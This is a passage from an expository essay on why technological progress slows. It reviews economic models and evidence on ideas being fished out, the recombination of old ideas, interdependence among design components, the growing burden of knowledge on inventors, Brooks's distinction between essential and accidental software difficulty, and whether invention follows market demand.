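Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this reasoning to explain a puzzle in American data. Research employment had increased sixfold in four decades, while annual patents and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. If a patent requires a record, meaning an idea better than all earlier ones, each new trial is less likely to produce a patent as past trials accumulate. A research force that grows at a steady rate therefore produces a constant number of patents. This yields steady percentage growth in productivity only if each patent brings the same percentage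 improvement on average, which requires the quality of ideas to follow a Pareto distribution. In the model, companies keep hiring researchers because a growing economy makes each patent more valuable.

Later data fit this account less well. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, but Jones reports 186,000 for 2019, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Under Kortum's model, he argues, such a rise would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which has not happened. Changes in patent law may have inflated the count, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which other economists identified by comparing each patent's wording with that of earlier and later patents. The number of these rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, though it was fairly stable from 1950, and grew much faster after 1980. He concludes that the evidence favours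 a pool with few outstanding designs, from which researchers draw ever more small improvements, but he accepts that no measure of innovation is solid.

### When a search stops paying

A company may stop searching the exponential pool even though better designs remain in it. Suppose the best design so far scores 5 and each extra point is worth $1 million. The next trial beats 5 with probability e^(−5), or about 1 in 148, and a new record adds one point on average, so the trial is worth about $6,700. When the best design scores 7, a trial is worth only about $900. A company that pays $5,000 per trial will stop once its best score passes about 5.3. If a testing robot cuts the cost to $500, the company will start again and continue until its best score passes about 7.6.

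For this reason Evenson and Kislev call exhaustion "an economic phenomenon". Cheaper testing or a rise in the value of improvement can reopen an abandoned field. But the effect is limited. In this pool, cutting the cost of testing to a tenth adds another 2.3 points before the search stops again.

### How earlier ideas help later ones

So far each trial has been independent, but one discovery often makes the next one easier. Jones, who also worked with Bloom on measuring research productivity, allows for this in his idea production function:

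new ideas per year = *α* × *R*^*λ* × *N*^*φ*

Here *R* is the number of researchers, *N* is the stock of ideas already found, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work, and a value of three-quarters corresponds to the check Bloom and colleagues ran. The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how the existing stock affects new research. If *φ* is positive, past ideas help on balance, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". If it is negative, finding ideas has become harder on balance. If *φ* is zero, the two effects cancel.

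The next table compares a team before and after the stock of ideas doubles. Its last column shows the long-run growth of the stock if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and *λ* is 1.

| *φ* | New ideas per year from the same team | Percentage growth from the same team | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | unchanged | keeps accelerating |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% | 2% a year |
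| 0 | unchanged | halves | 1% a year |
| −1 | halves | falls to a quarter | 0.5% a year |

Percentage growth falls in every row where *φ* is below 1, including the one where past ideas help. At *φ* = 0.5 the team finds more ideas than before, but the stock of ideas has grown faster than the team's output. Two people who disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find may therefore both be right, if one counts ideas and the other measures percentage growth. Jones uses "fishing out" only for a negative *φ*, but research productivity as economists usually measure it falls whenever *φ* is below 1.

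Dividing the production function by *N* gives the growth rate of the stock, *α* × *R*^*λ* ÷ *N*^(1−*φ*). This rate stays constant in the long run only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when the stock grows at *λ*/(1 − *φ*) times the growth rate of the research force. With a constant number of researchers and *φ* below 1, new ideas still arrive every year, but the growth rate falls towards zero.

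The Pareto pool is a special case of the same formula, with performance in place of *N* and *φ* = −1. The performance of its best design after *n* trials is proportional to √*n*, so the gain from one more trial halves whenever performance doubles. The exponential pool has no single *φ*, because each doubling of performance cuts the gain per trial by a larger factor than the one before.

The help inventors get from earlier ideas may also weaken. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, looked for this in patent citations, where inventors name the earlier patents they built on. They took a 1-in-100 sample of American patents from 1975 to 1992, about 12,600 patents, and traced more than 80,000 citations back as far as 1900. After allowing for the way knowledge goes out of date, they estimated that an average idea from the start of the century had helped later inventors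 about five times as much as a recent one. They also estimated that the stock of useful public knowledge fell by about 30 percent between 1960 and 1990, which should have lowered research productivity. They caution that the result depends on treating citations as a measure of ideas used. Inventors may cite less, or cite differently, without learning any less from one another.

### Combining old ideas

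Each new idea can also be combined with others to make more. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models research as crossing old ideas, the way a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman's own example is Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp. Ten ideas form 45 possible pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form nearly half a million. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn all these possible ideas into usable ones.

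Jones lets a recipe include any number of ingredients, not just two. With *N* ingredients there are 2^*N* recipes, about a thousand for 10 ingredients and a million for 20. Many of them will be useless. When Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

But the number of recipes makes up for their poor quality. In the exponential pool, the performance of the best design rises with the logarithm of the number of draws. With *N* ingredients there are 2^*N* recipes, and the logarithm of 2^*N* is proportional to *N*. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so adds about 0.7 to the performance of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, so does performance, which means exponential progress no longer requires a Pareto pool. Combining ingredients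 does not remove a ceiling, however. In the uniform pool, the recipes from 20 ingredients bring the best result to within about a millionth of 1, and no further ingredient can take it past 1.

The weak point in this argument is Jones's assumption that researchers learn how good every recipe is. The 20th ingredient adds about 500,000 recipes and the 30th more than 500 million. Jones replies that people can dismiss chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves, so only the promising recipes take time. That may be true for some fields and some searchers, but no cook can tell from a list of chemicals which one will treat an allergy. Jones also treats the recipes as independent draws, although two recipes that share most of their ingredients will often perform alike.

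Drug chemistry is one of the few fields where researchers can count combinations. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, breaks each patented anti-allergic drug into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule behaves. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs were new combinations of groups that chemists had already used. Only 13 percent introduced a new group, and that share fell over time. When Teng removes recombination from a model fitted to these data, growth drops by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero. The eventual fall to zero is built into the model, and the data cover only one class of drugs. They also count new molecules whether or not they treat patients better. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group raised their makers' share prices more and attracted more citations.

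### How new science refills the pool

Evenson and Kislev distinguish applied research, which draws designs from the pool, from basic research, which changes the pool. Basic research may raise the average quality of the designs, increase their variety, or open a new pool. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines increased variety by collecting 15,000 kinds of rice.

In 1929, breeders in Barbados changed the pool of seedlings they tested by starting to choose parent plants for the traits they wanted. The new programme released 14 commercially important varieties in ten years. Breeders tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five varieties and 2,700 for each of the next nine. Over the same decade, the station's old programme of random crosses needed about 13,000 seedlings per success.

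Those figures support the idea that success becomes rarer as a pool is fished out and recovers with a new one, but the decline was much less steep than the simple model predicts. If every successful variety had to beat all earlier ones, the total number of seedlings would have to grow about 2.7-fold for each further success. The number of seedlings per success actually rose by only half. This is probably because a variety could succeed on one type of soil without being the best everywhere, and breeders may also have become better at choosing parents.

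Evenson and Kislev also work out that if basic research keeps improving the pool at a constant rate while applied researchers run a constant number of trials each year, practical technology ends up improving at the same rate as basic knowledge. Suppose science adds 0.1 a year to every design in the exponential pool. With one trial a year, the best design settles about 2.3 above the bottom of the pool, and with ten trials a year it settles about 4.6 above it. The larger programme produces permanently better technology, but in both cases technology improves by 0.1 a year. In this model, a government that increased testing without increasing basic research would see a burst of progress followed by a return to the old pace.

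Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, argues that refilling is less smooth, with a technology advancing through a series of barriers and breakthroughs. Researchers may struggle with a known barrier for decades. Overcoming it opens up new opportunities, and a small amount of research brings large gains. The gains then shrink as researchers use up these opportunities, until they meet the next barrier. Performance over time follows an S-curve.

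His example of the ship's chronometer shows how the breakthrough can come from another field. Seventeenth-century scientists, Newton among them, knew that accurate navigation required a clock that kept time on a rolling ship, where a pendulum was useless. A spring-driven clock would work, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed the crucible process in the 1740s. Clockmakers could not have replenished their supply of ideas by trying more clock designs. A record of their efforts would have shown a long period of low research productivity, with no indication of when it would end.

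Ayres's account also implies that the pool of ideas refills irregularly. Evenson and Kislev's steady state assumes that basic knowledge advances by the same amount every year, but crucible steel arrived once and opened opportunities in several trades at the same time. Forecasts that extend the trend from the years just after a breakthrough will therefore tend to be too high, and those based on the years before it will be too low.

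### Judging ease in advance

A sceptic can object that people call an idea easy only because somebody has already had it. If the order of discovery is the only evidence of difficulty, then "researchers find the easy ideas first" is true by definition. Any slowdown can then be attributed to a shortage of easy ideas, even one that follows a budget cut or a change in what buyers want. The problem is worse because nobody can observe the ideas that remain undiscovered.

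The best reply is to measure difficulty independently, by counting attempts. In Barbados the same station ran both breeding programmes in the same decade, for the same growers, and the programme using the old pool needed five to seven times as many seedlings per success. Weak demand for better cane cannot explain that difference, since it would have affected both programmes. Better breeders on the new programme could explain the gap only if they were extraordinarily good. Teng's method also avoids hindsight, because it classifies a drug as novel from its chemical structure, whether or not the drug later succeeds. The decline in novelty therefore does not depend on anyone's opinion of which drugs were obvious.

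Ayres goes further, arguing that technically sophisticated people can foresee most major opportunities. As evidence he cites simultaneous inventions such as the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell in Boston and Elisha Gray in Chicago filed patent documents for it on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that the conditions for an invention can be in place before anyone makes it. But they are easier to remember than the opportunities that experts foresaw and that came to nothing, so they are weak evidence of how reliable such foresight is.

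The search models only partly answer the objection. Kortum's version made the testable prediction that the flow of patents would be constant, and later data count against it. Jones then matched the new data by using a different distribution and adding combinations. Some choice of distribution and *φ* will fit almost any history of progress, so a good fit is weak evidence that fishing-out caused a particular slowdown.

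Counting attempts is also limited because it measures only the ideas researchers are exploring. In 1971, such a count would have made it seem that error-correcting codes could barely be improved, although Gallager had already published much better ones.

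## When the system becomes harder to change

Once someone finds a better idea, a designer still has to fit it into a technology whose other parts suit the old version, and has to know enough to do so. Writers use the word "complexity" for both difficulties. The first comes from interdependence among the parts of the design. The second comes from the burden of knowledge on designers, which is the growing amount a person must learn before reaching the frontier of a field.

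A system's parts can depend closely on one another without the system being hard to learn, and the reverse is also possible. The gears of a mechanical watch are closely interdependent, yet one watchmaker can learn how the whole watch works. A mathematician may study for ten years before proving a new theorem, but no one has to revise the old theorems as a result.

### Parts that have to change together

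McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how interdependence affects the pace of progress. They treat a technology as a list of components whose costs add up to the total cost. A component can be a physical part or a step in a factory process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Links between components record which ones depend on which. Designers make a long series of attempts at improvement, and each attempt has four steps:

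1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for the chosen component and for each one that depends on it.
4. Add up the new costs of this group. If the sum is lower than before, keep all the changes, and otherwise keep none of them.

Let *d* be the number of components in the group, including the chosen one. When *d* is 1, each component can be changed on its own. When *d* is 5, changing one component means changing four others.

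Suppose a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component now costs 0.1. A component that stands alone improves if its new cost is below 0.1, a chance of 1 in 10 per attempt. Two linked components improve only if their new costs add up to less than 0.2, a chance of 1 in 50. For five linked components, the chance is 1 in 3,840. The difference widens as the technology gets better. Once designers have halved every cost to 0.05, the lone component still has a 1 in 20 chance of improving, but the group of five has a chance of only about 1 in 123,000.

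In the long run the total cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(*γd*))

Here *γ* (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance of drawing a cost below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*γ*, so a higher *γ* means cheap versions are rarer. The equally likely costs in the example correspond to a *γ* of 1. By the power law, halving the cost takes a total of 2^(*γd*) times as many attempts as designers have made so far. The table shows the results for a *γ* of 1.

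| Components that change together (*d*) | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost when attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 5 | 32 times | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |

After 1,000 attempts, a team needs another 1,000 to halve the cost if the components stand alone, and about a million more if ten of them change together. The first row is the uniform pool from the search models, where the lowest possible cost is zero. Fishing-out therefore affects every row, and interdependence makes it more severe.

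The exponent doesn't depend on the number of components. A design with a thousand loosely linked parts improves slowly for longer at the start than one with ten, but in the long run it improves just as fast with each doubling of attempts. In this model, a technology can grow very large without becoming harder to improve, as long as its parts don't become more entangled.

In real designs, some components have many more links than others. A component can improve whenever designers rework any group that contains it, so its pace depends mainly on the smallest such group. Suppose one component belongs only to groups of four or more, while every other component belongs to a group of one or two. That component improves more slowly than the rest and gradually comes to make up most of the total cost, until the whole technology improves at its pace. When McNerney and colleagues simulated a design like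 this, the cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when that component improved. Flat stretches like those Sood and colleagues found in performance records can therefore occur without a ceiling or a loss of interest among buyers.

The model probably exaggerates the penalty for large groups. Its simulated designers choose at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. Each attempt also gives every linked component a new random cost, which can erase earlier gains. Real engineers who change one part usually adjust its neighbours and keep most of what already worked.

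In many industries, unit cost reportedly falls by about 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. If production is a fair proxy for attempts, this rate corresponds to a *γd* of about 3. Three linked components with a *γ* of 1 would produce it, but so would independent components with a *γ* of 3. Cost data alone cannot distinguish these cases, even though reducing the links between components would help only in the first.

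### Interdependence in the patent record

The power law describes progress per attempt. If the number of attempts grows by a steady percentage each year, the cost also falls by a steady percentage each year, and a larger *d* makes that yearly fall smaller. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested a similar prediction, that a technology's yearly rate of improvement is inversely proportional to its interdependence. Their data covered 27 technologies, with improvement rates from 3 to 65 percent a year.

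Interdependence was harder to measure. Engineers can map the links in a product by interviewing its designers, but this is slow, and Basnet and Magee found only one published map for a technology whose improvement rate they knew. They used patents instead, because inventors often describe what was wrong with earlier designs. Two researchers read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and CT scanners, looking for conflicts between functions, clashes between components and harmful side effects. They then chose words that usually signalled such passages. They rejected "problem", which referred to something else 42 percent of the time, and kept the roots of six words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome".

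The researchers then counted these words in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology, adjusting for the length of the text. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56, so the count accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in rates. An earlier version, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), reports that aircraft had the highest count, followed by electric power transmission, and that CT scanners had the lowest. It also reports correlations between 0.41 and 0.81 for 20 random selections of 14 technologies. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single technology, but the selections overlap heavily, so they are not 20 separate tests.

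The correlation fits the model, but other explanations are possible. Patents on machines that can kill their passengers may use "prevent" and "fail" more often, regardless of how many links the machines contain. Slow improvement may also leave inventors with more unsolved problems to describe. Differences in research effort could be another explanation. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* found no sign that technologies improved faster when more research effort went into them directly, although it acknowledges that its measures of effort may have been poor.

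The comparison is also between different technologies, so it does not show that any one of them slowed because its parts became more interdependent. To show that, researchers would need maps of the same product at different dates, which McNerney and colleagues suggest collecting. The nearest evidence comes from *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, which uses patents to build an index of complexity for 655 technologies. The median rose in most years between 1980 and 2015, but the index describes patents, not the links between a product's parts. Complexity also does not have to rise. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes stone tools from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, where the typical number of blows needed to make a tool stayed constant for about 95,000 years.

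### What designers have to learn first

Every person starts out knowing nothing and learns at a limited rate, so each discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn. Benjamin Jones (2008), who is not the Jones of the recipe model, argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that inventors can respond by studying longer or by mastering a narrower subject. Inventors who specialize then have to work in teams. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they depended on a third engineer, Federico Faggin, who did.

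In Jones's model a project needs all the underlying knowledge of its field, so the size of the team depends on how much of it each member covers. If each covers half, two people are enough. If the knowledge then doubles and people respond by learning 20 percent more, each covers only 30 percent of the field and the project needs four people.

To see whether inventors behave this way, Jones studied 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents do not give inventors' ages, so he looked up 224,152 inventors by name and postcode on a public-records website and found a unique match for 56,281. He measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed field from one patent to the next. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975.

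| Measure | Change over time | Where the underlying knowledge is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 to 2.33 | larger teams |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field | down about 6% per decade | lower |
| Age at first patent | up about 0.66 years per decade | almost no difference |

Team size grew in all 36 technical categories, and the chance of changing field fell in 34 of them. To compare field changes, Jones used only pairs of patents filed within three years of each other, because the records stop in 1999 and would otherwise miss long gaps between later patents.

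Surprisingly, inventors do not start later in fields where there is more to learn. Drug inventors work in teams twice as large as those of amusement-device inventors, but in 31 of the 36 categories inventors start at about 29. Jones argues that a field that took much longer to learn and paid no better would attract fewer people, so entrants to such fields study for about as long as everyone else and learn a narrower part of the subject. Over time, however, inventors have been studying for longer and specialising more. This suggests that the frontier has moved further away, since longer study should otherwise have made them broader.

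A 35 percent increase in team size would cut patents per inventor by about a quarter if each member spent as much time on a patent as before. Members of larger teams may each do less, so the loss is probably smaller. Jones also concedes that each of his findings could have another explanation. For example, cheaper communication would enlarge teams even if inventors had no more to learn.

Jones's evidence on age is his weakest. The inventors he matched to their ages are not a random sample, because only those who had not yet signed over their patent rights listed a postcode. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, in *The Age of Invention*, have since matched about 1.5 million inventors to their ages, 27 times as many. According to Brandeis University's *The age of invention*, which describes research by two of them, 22 percent of first-time filers were over 50. Jones counted only people who first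 appeared in his records between the ages of 25 and 35, because an older newcomer might have held patents from before the records began. He found no upward trend among people who started after 35, so the rise in starting age applies only to some inventors. The trends in team size and specialisation do not depend on age data.

Starting later may affect the kind of inventions people make. In *Invention and the Life Course*, Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021) found that older inventors' patents cite more earlier work but tend to be less disruptive, judging by later citations. They did not test whether inventors are starting later.

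### When ideas are plentiful but changes are expensive

The burden of knowledge looks the same as fishing-out in the overall growth figures. Jones's equation for long-run growth adds the two, and he suggests that a rising burden may explain why ideas seem fished out. Interdependence has a similar effect on a cost curve. The three differ in which part of the work becomes harder.

Suppose an aircraft engineer can find a lighter bracket for $10,000, and each neighbouring part costs $50,000 to redesign and test again. If the bracket affects two other parts, the improvement costs $110,000. If it affects eight, it costs $410,000. Research productivity is almost three-quarters lower in the second case, although lighter brackets are just as easy to find. A brilliant engineer who could find them for nothing would save only $10,000 of the $410,000. If the cost had risen because lighter brackets were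 harder to find, most of the money would go on designs that turned out to be no lighter, and the same engineer could save nearly all of it.

A record of why attempts failed can help show whether ideas are used up or the parts depend too much on each other. If ideas are used up, most candidates are no better than the old part even when engineers test them on their own. If the parts are interdependent, many candidates do well on the test bench but lose their advantage once installed, or are never installed because redesigning the rest of the system would cost too much.

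This distinction is hard to apply to large computer programs because several difficulties occur together. Physics sets no obvious ceiling on what a program can do, and demand is strong because the users of a successful program keep inventing new uses for it. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the software engineer Frederick Brooks divided the difficulties of building software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from specifying, designing and testing the software's own structure of data, relationships and procedures. Accidental difficulties, such as awkward programming languages or long waits for a computer, come from putting that structure into a form the machine can run.

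Brooks used this division to derive a limit on what better tools can do. If accidental work takes a share *a* of the total, removing all of it makes programmers 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. A share of one-half allows at most a doubling, and a tenfold gain requires a share of at least nine-tenths. Brooks reports that most observers credited high-level languages, which let programmers write in terms closer to the problem, with at least a fivefold gain. If they were right, at least four-fifths of the earlier work was accidental, and the next language had much less left to remove. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years.

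The history of programming tools looks like fishing-out, because programmers removed the largest accidental difficulties first. Adding features to an old program is slow even when users suggest plenty of them, because each one has to work with everything already there. Brooks notes that it is hard to extend a complex program without causing side effects. A software company could have both problems at once, and a new programming language would do little about the second.

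Essential difficulty also includes deciding precisely what to build. Brooks considers this the hardest single task, because clients cannot fully specify a program until they have tried some versions of it. The problem would remain even if the program's parts were independent.

Brooks did not measure how programmers spent their time, so his claim that essential work now dominates rests on his experience. The distinction between essential and accidental work can also become circular, because if a new tool removes a difficulty that everyone thought essential, a defender of Brooks can say it was really accidental. The ten-year forecast avoids this problem because it specifies the size of the improvement and a date. But it was a judgement about the tools of 1986, including rule-based AI, and gives little guidance on later ones.

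### Modular designs and their limits

Engineers can reduce interdependence by cutting links between parts. In a modular design, parts interact only through fixed connections, so engineers can change a part freely as long as its connections stay the same. In McNerney and colleagues' model, reducing *d* from 5 to 2 means that halving the cost takes 4 times as many attempts instead of 32 times as many. But the badly placed component sets the long-run pace of improvement, so cutting links elsewhere brings only a temporary gain.

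Physics limits how independent a system's parts can be. Basnet and Magee summarise an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. On a chip, each circuit draws almost no power from the one before it, so designers can change one without disturbing the other. A machine that transmits power works efficiently only when the part supplying the power is matched to the part receiving it, so changing one affects the other. High power also produces large side effects, such as heat, that engineers spend much of their time controlling. Whitney's argument may help explain why aircraft ranked first in the word count and why chip designers have found modular design so useful.

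Weight is another obstacle. Designers of machines that must be light save material by giving one part several jobs. An airliner's wing, for example, lifts the aircraft, holds its fuel and carries its engines. Separating those jobs would make each easier to improve, but it would also make the aircraft heavier. An airline would pay more for fuel now in return for faster improvement later, and a competitor flying integrated aircraft could undercut it in the meantime.

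Programmers have long divided software into modules that hide their inner workings from one another. Brooks thought this worthwhile but limited by what he called conformity, the need for software to fit rules and systems outside it. A payroll program has to match tax rules, union agreements and banks' file formats, which different people designed at different times for their own reasons. Redesigning the program alone can't simplify those requirements.

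Organisations can change their side of the connection, though, as Brooks describes. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program written to fit the company's own procedures. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 office computer could not, so companies bought standard packages and changed their procedures to suit them. The packages had become only slightly more flexible. The complexity disappeared because companies decided that their special procedures were not worth paying for.

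When designers cannot remove the links between parts, they can still limit the problems those links cause by testing each change as they make it. Brooks recommends starting with a program that runs but does almost nothing, then adding one function at a time. An error then probably lies in the latest addition or in how it works with the rest. He reports that his student teams could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build from a full specification. That is one teacher's experience, and aircraft makers would find the method harder to copy, because an aircraft needs its wings before it can fly.

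Modules also reduce the burden of knowledge, because a specialist needs to understand only one module and its connections. Someone still has to know enough about the whole system to decide where the connections should go, and that person's burden grows with the system. Jones sees two ways the burden itself could fall. A scientific revolution might replace many separate facts with a simpler theory, leaving later researchers with less to learn. Better teaching could also pass knowledge on faster, though Jones expects human physiology to limit the speed of learning.

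## When fewer people want the improvement

Shrinking demand slows progress without making research any harder. Suppose the lighter aircraft bracket from the earlier example costs $410,000 to introduce, and airlines will pay $1,000 more for each aircraft that has it. The maker breaks even at 410 aircraft, so it will introduce the bracket if it expects to sell 800 but not if it expects to sell 300.

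Economists have long disagreed about how many slowdowns come from falling demand. In *Secular Movements in Production and Prices* (1930), Simon Kuznets argued that technical progress in an industry slows as its possibilities are used up. Jacob Schmookler, in two 1962 papers and a 1966 book, argued that invention follows the market, so inventors leave an industry when its sales stop growing.

Kuznets surveyed the technical histories of the cotton, wool, iron and steel, shoe, paper and copper industries. According to Burns (1934), in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, Kuznets found that progress had slowed in all of them except copper, and Burns doubted that exception. Nearly all industries grew more slowly as they aged, and Kuznets considered slowing technical progress the main reason. Burns examined 142 American production series from about 1870 onwards, and in 122 of them growth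 slowed faster than the country's population growth did.

Burns explains the slackening by saying that the more an industry has improved, the less there is left to improve. Early improvements to the steam engine did leave less coal to save, but engines still had plenty of room to get more work from each pound. Between 1769 and 1778 the engineers John Smeaton and James Watt cut the coal that an engine burned from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 9. No later engineer could match that saving of 21 pounds, because only 9 were left. But a pound of good coal contains about five horsepower-hours of energy, so an engine burning 9 pounds turned only about 2 percent of that energy into work. Cutting 9 pounds to 3 would have tripled the work from each pound, almost repeating the earlier gain.

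Burns makes an exception for changes in an industry's basic technique, such as the rotary kiln that cement makers adopted around 1890, but thinks such changes are rare. He notes that treating each one as the start of a new industry would make the rule almost universally true. The rule would also be nearly impossible to refute, since any revival would count as a different industry.

### Railway patents and railway investment

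Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge as Determinants of Industrial Invention*, used American railways to test the opposite view. He compared about 90,000 railway patents with railway investment and with share prices, which he took as a sign of expected profit. He smoothed the figures to bring out swings lasting a decade or more. The table gives the main turning points from 1870 on.

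| Turning point | Share prices | Investment | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1873 | 1870 | about 1875 |
| Trough | 1875 | 1876 | 1877 |
| Peak | 1889 | 1891 | 1892 |
| Trough | 1891–93 | 1897 | 1898 |
| All-time peak | 1908 | 1911 | 1912 |
| Trough | 1920 | 1917–20 | 1921 |
| Peak | 1928 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Trough | 1935 | 1933–34 | 1936 |

The number of patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did. The Patent Office took about a year to grant a patent before the First World War and about two years between the wars, so inventing and investment changed direction at roughly the same time.

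Railway investment seems to have followed demand for transport rather than new inventions. Railway traffic and employment usually changed direction one to seven years before investment did. If each wave of invention had set off the next wave of building, investment should have reached its all-time peak in the 1920s, one wave after patents did, but it did not. Each wave of patents also lasted about as long as the wave of investment under way at the time, not the one that followed. Schmookler then tried a list of about 250 important railway inventions, in case a few great ones had driven the building. Although he dated the turning points to favour that idea wherever he had a choice, important inventions turned upwards after investment on four occasions and before it on only three.

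Schmookler offers several reasons why inventors would follow investment. An improved brake earns the most when railways are buying many new carriages, so an inventor who has shelved such an idea has the most reason to finish it then. Buyers notice a machine's faults when they are deciding whether to buy it. Companies also commonly set research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales.

After about 1910 all three railway series went into a long decline. Schmookler attributes this to road transport, writing that investors and inventors "simply turned to more remunerative fields". At the end of the chapter he calls this explanation an over-simplification, because he thinks the car itself came more from rising incomes and a taste for private travel than from new technology. He does not consider whether railway engineers were also running out of good ideas.

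His patent counts could not have settled that question, because they measure how often people invented, not how much each invention improved the railways. They also omit general work on steam and diesel engines, which served many industries, so much of the development behind the diesel locomotive is missing from the counts for the decades when railway invention seems to fade.

The other industries Schmookler studied give mixed support to the idea that invention follows demand. Oil refining had one wave of patents when people wanted kerosene for lamps and another when they wanted gasoline for cars. The second wave came with a new market, but making gasoline also raised new technical problems, which may have given refiners new ideas to work on. In farming, patents on implements fell after 1915 while investment in machinery kept rising, though unevenly. Schmookler (1962), in *Economic Sources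 of Inventive Activity*, suggests that invention in some branches of agriculture may have followed the number of farmers rather than the sales of implements. That is plausible, but a theory is easier to confirm if its measure of demand can be chosen after seeing the data.

### How closely invention follows the market

Schmookler's best-known evidence, from his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*, compares industries rather than following one over time. He counted patents on equipment for up to 23 industries. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patent counts, and an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents.

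Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test because the earlier sample leaned towards old industries such as clothing, timber and paper. He used 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations had received between June 1976 and March 1977. Four students, most of them trained in chemistry or engineering, read each patent and recorded which industries would use the invention. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents. For patents on new materials, an industry's purchases of materials accounted for only 15 percent of the variation.

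The response was also smaller. Among industries with at least one equipment patent, those that invested twice as much attracted about 60 percent more patents. Scherer gives several possible reasons for the weaker fit, including errors in his own classification and the shorter period his patents covered. Both versions of the test are good evidence that inventors work more for large markets than for small ones. But they compare industries over a short span of years, so they can't show whether a particular industry slowed because its market shrank.

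Schmookler thought that demand determines which industries inventions are for, but that science helps determine which industries produce them. Chemical and electronics companies, which can draw on extensive scientific knowledge, make more inventions per dollar of sales than companies in most other industries. A chemical company can sell a new process to a textile mill, so the mill's technology can improve even if textile companies invent little themselves.

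Nathan Rosenberg objected in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) that demand cannot explain which inventions become possible or when. People have always wanted cures for infections, but doctors could do little about most of them until the science of bacteria developed in the nineteenth century. Textile makers mechanised cotton earlier than wool partly because cotton fibres were easier for machines to handle, not because people wanted cotton cloth more.

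To look for the influence of science, Schmookler had four researchers list about 1,000 important inventions in railways, farming, paper and oil refining, and note anything that had prompted them. They found no recorded prompt for most of the inventions. Where there was one, it was almost always a practical problem in the industry, and a scientific discovery was the direct stimulus in only one or two cases. Schmookler compares science to a reference book that inventors consult when they need it. But Rosenberg's examples concern science that didn't exist yet, and a list of successful inventions can't include those that were impossible without it.

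The disagreement matters for public spending. Rosenberg and David Mowery later wrote a wider critique of the studies that favoured demand. According to AcaWiki's summary, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, if demand drives invention, that would be an argument against public funding of basic science, since the market would produce whatever people needed.

### Changes in demand that researchers did not cause

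The effect of demand is hard to measure in railways and refineries because their markets and their technical possibilities changed together. A cleaner test needs a change in demand unrelated to what researchers have discovered.

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the changing age of the American population to measure shifts in the size of drug markets. The large generation born after the Second World War was young in 1970 and middle-aged by the 1990s, so the market for drugs that young people use shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people use. Acemoglu and Linn calculated how much each age group spent on each type of drug, then held those spending patterns fixed and let only the number of people in each age group change. The resulting shifts in market size came from births decades earlier, which drug researchers could not have influenced.

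They compared these shifts with the drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1 percent increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to about 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that type. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. If companies kept developing drugs until each earned no more than before, a market 1 percent larger would support only about 1 percent more drugs. Part of the response came from generic drugs, which copy existing ones and need little research.

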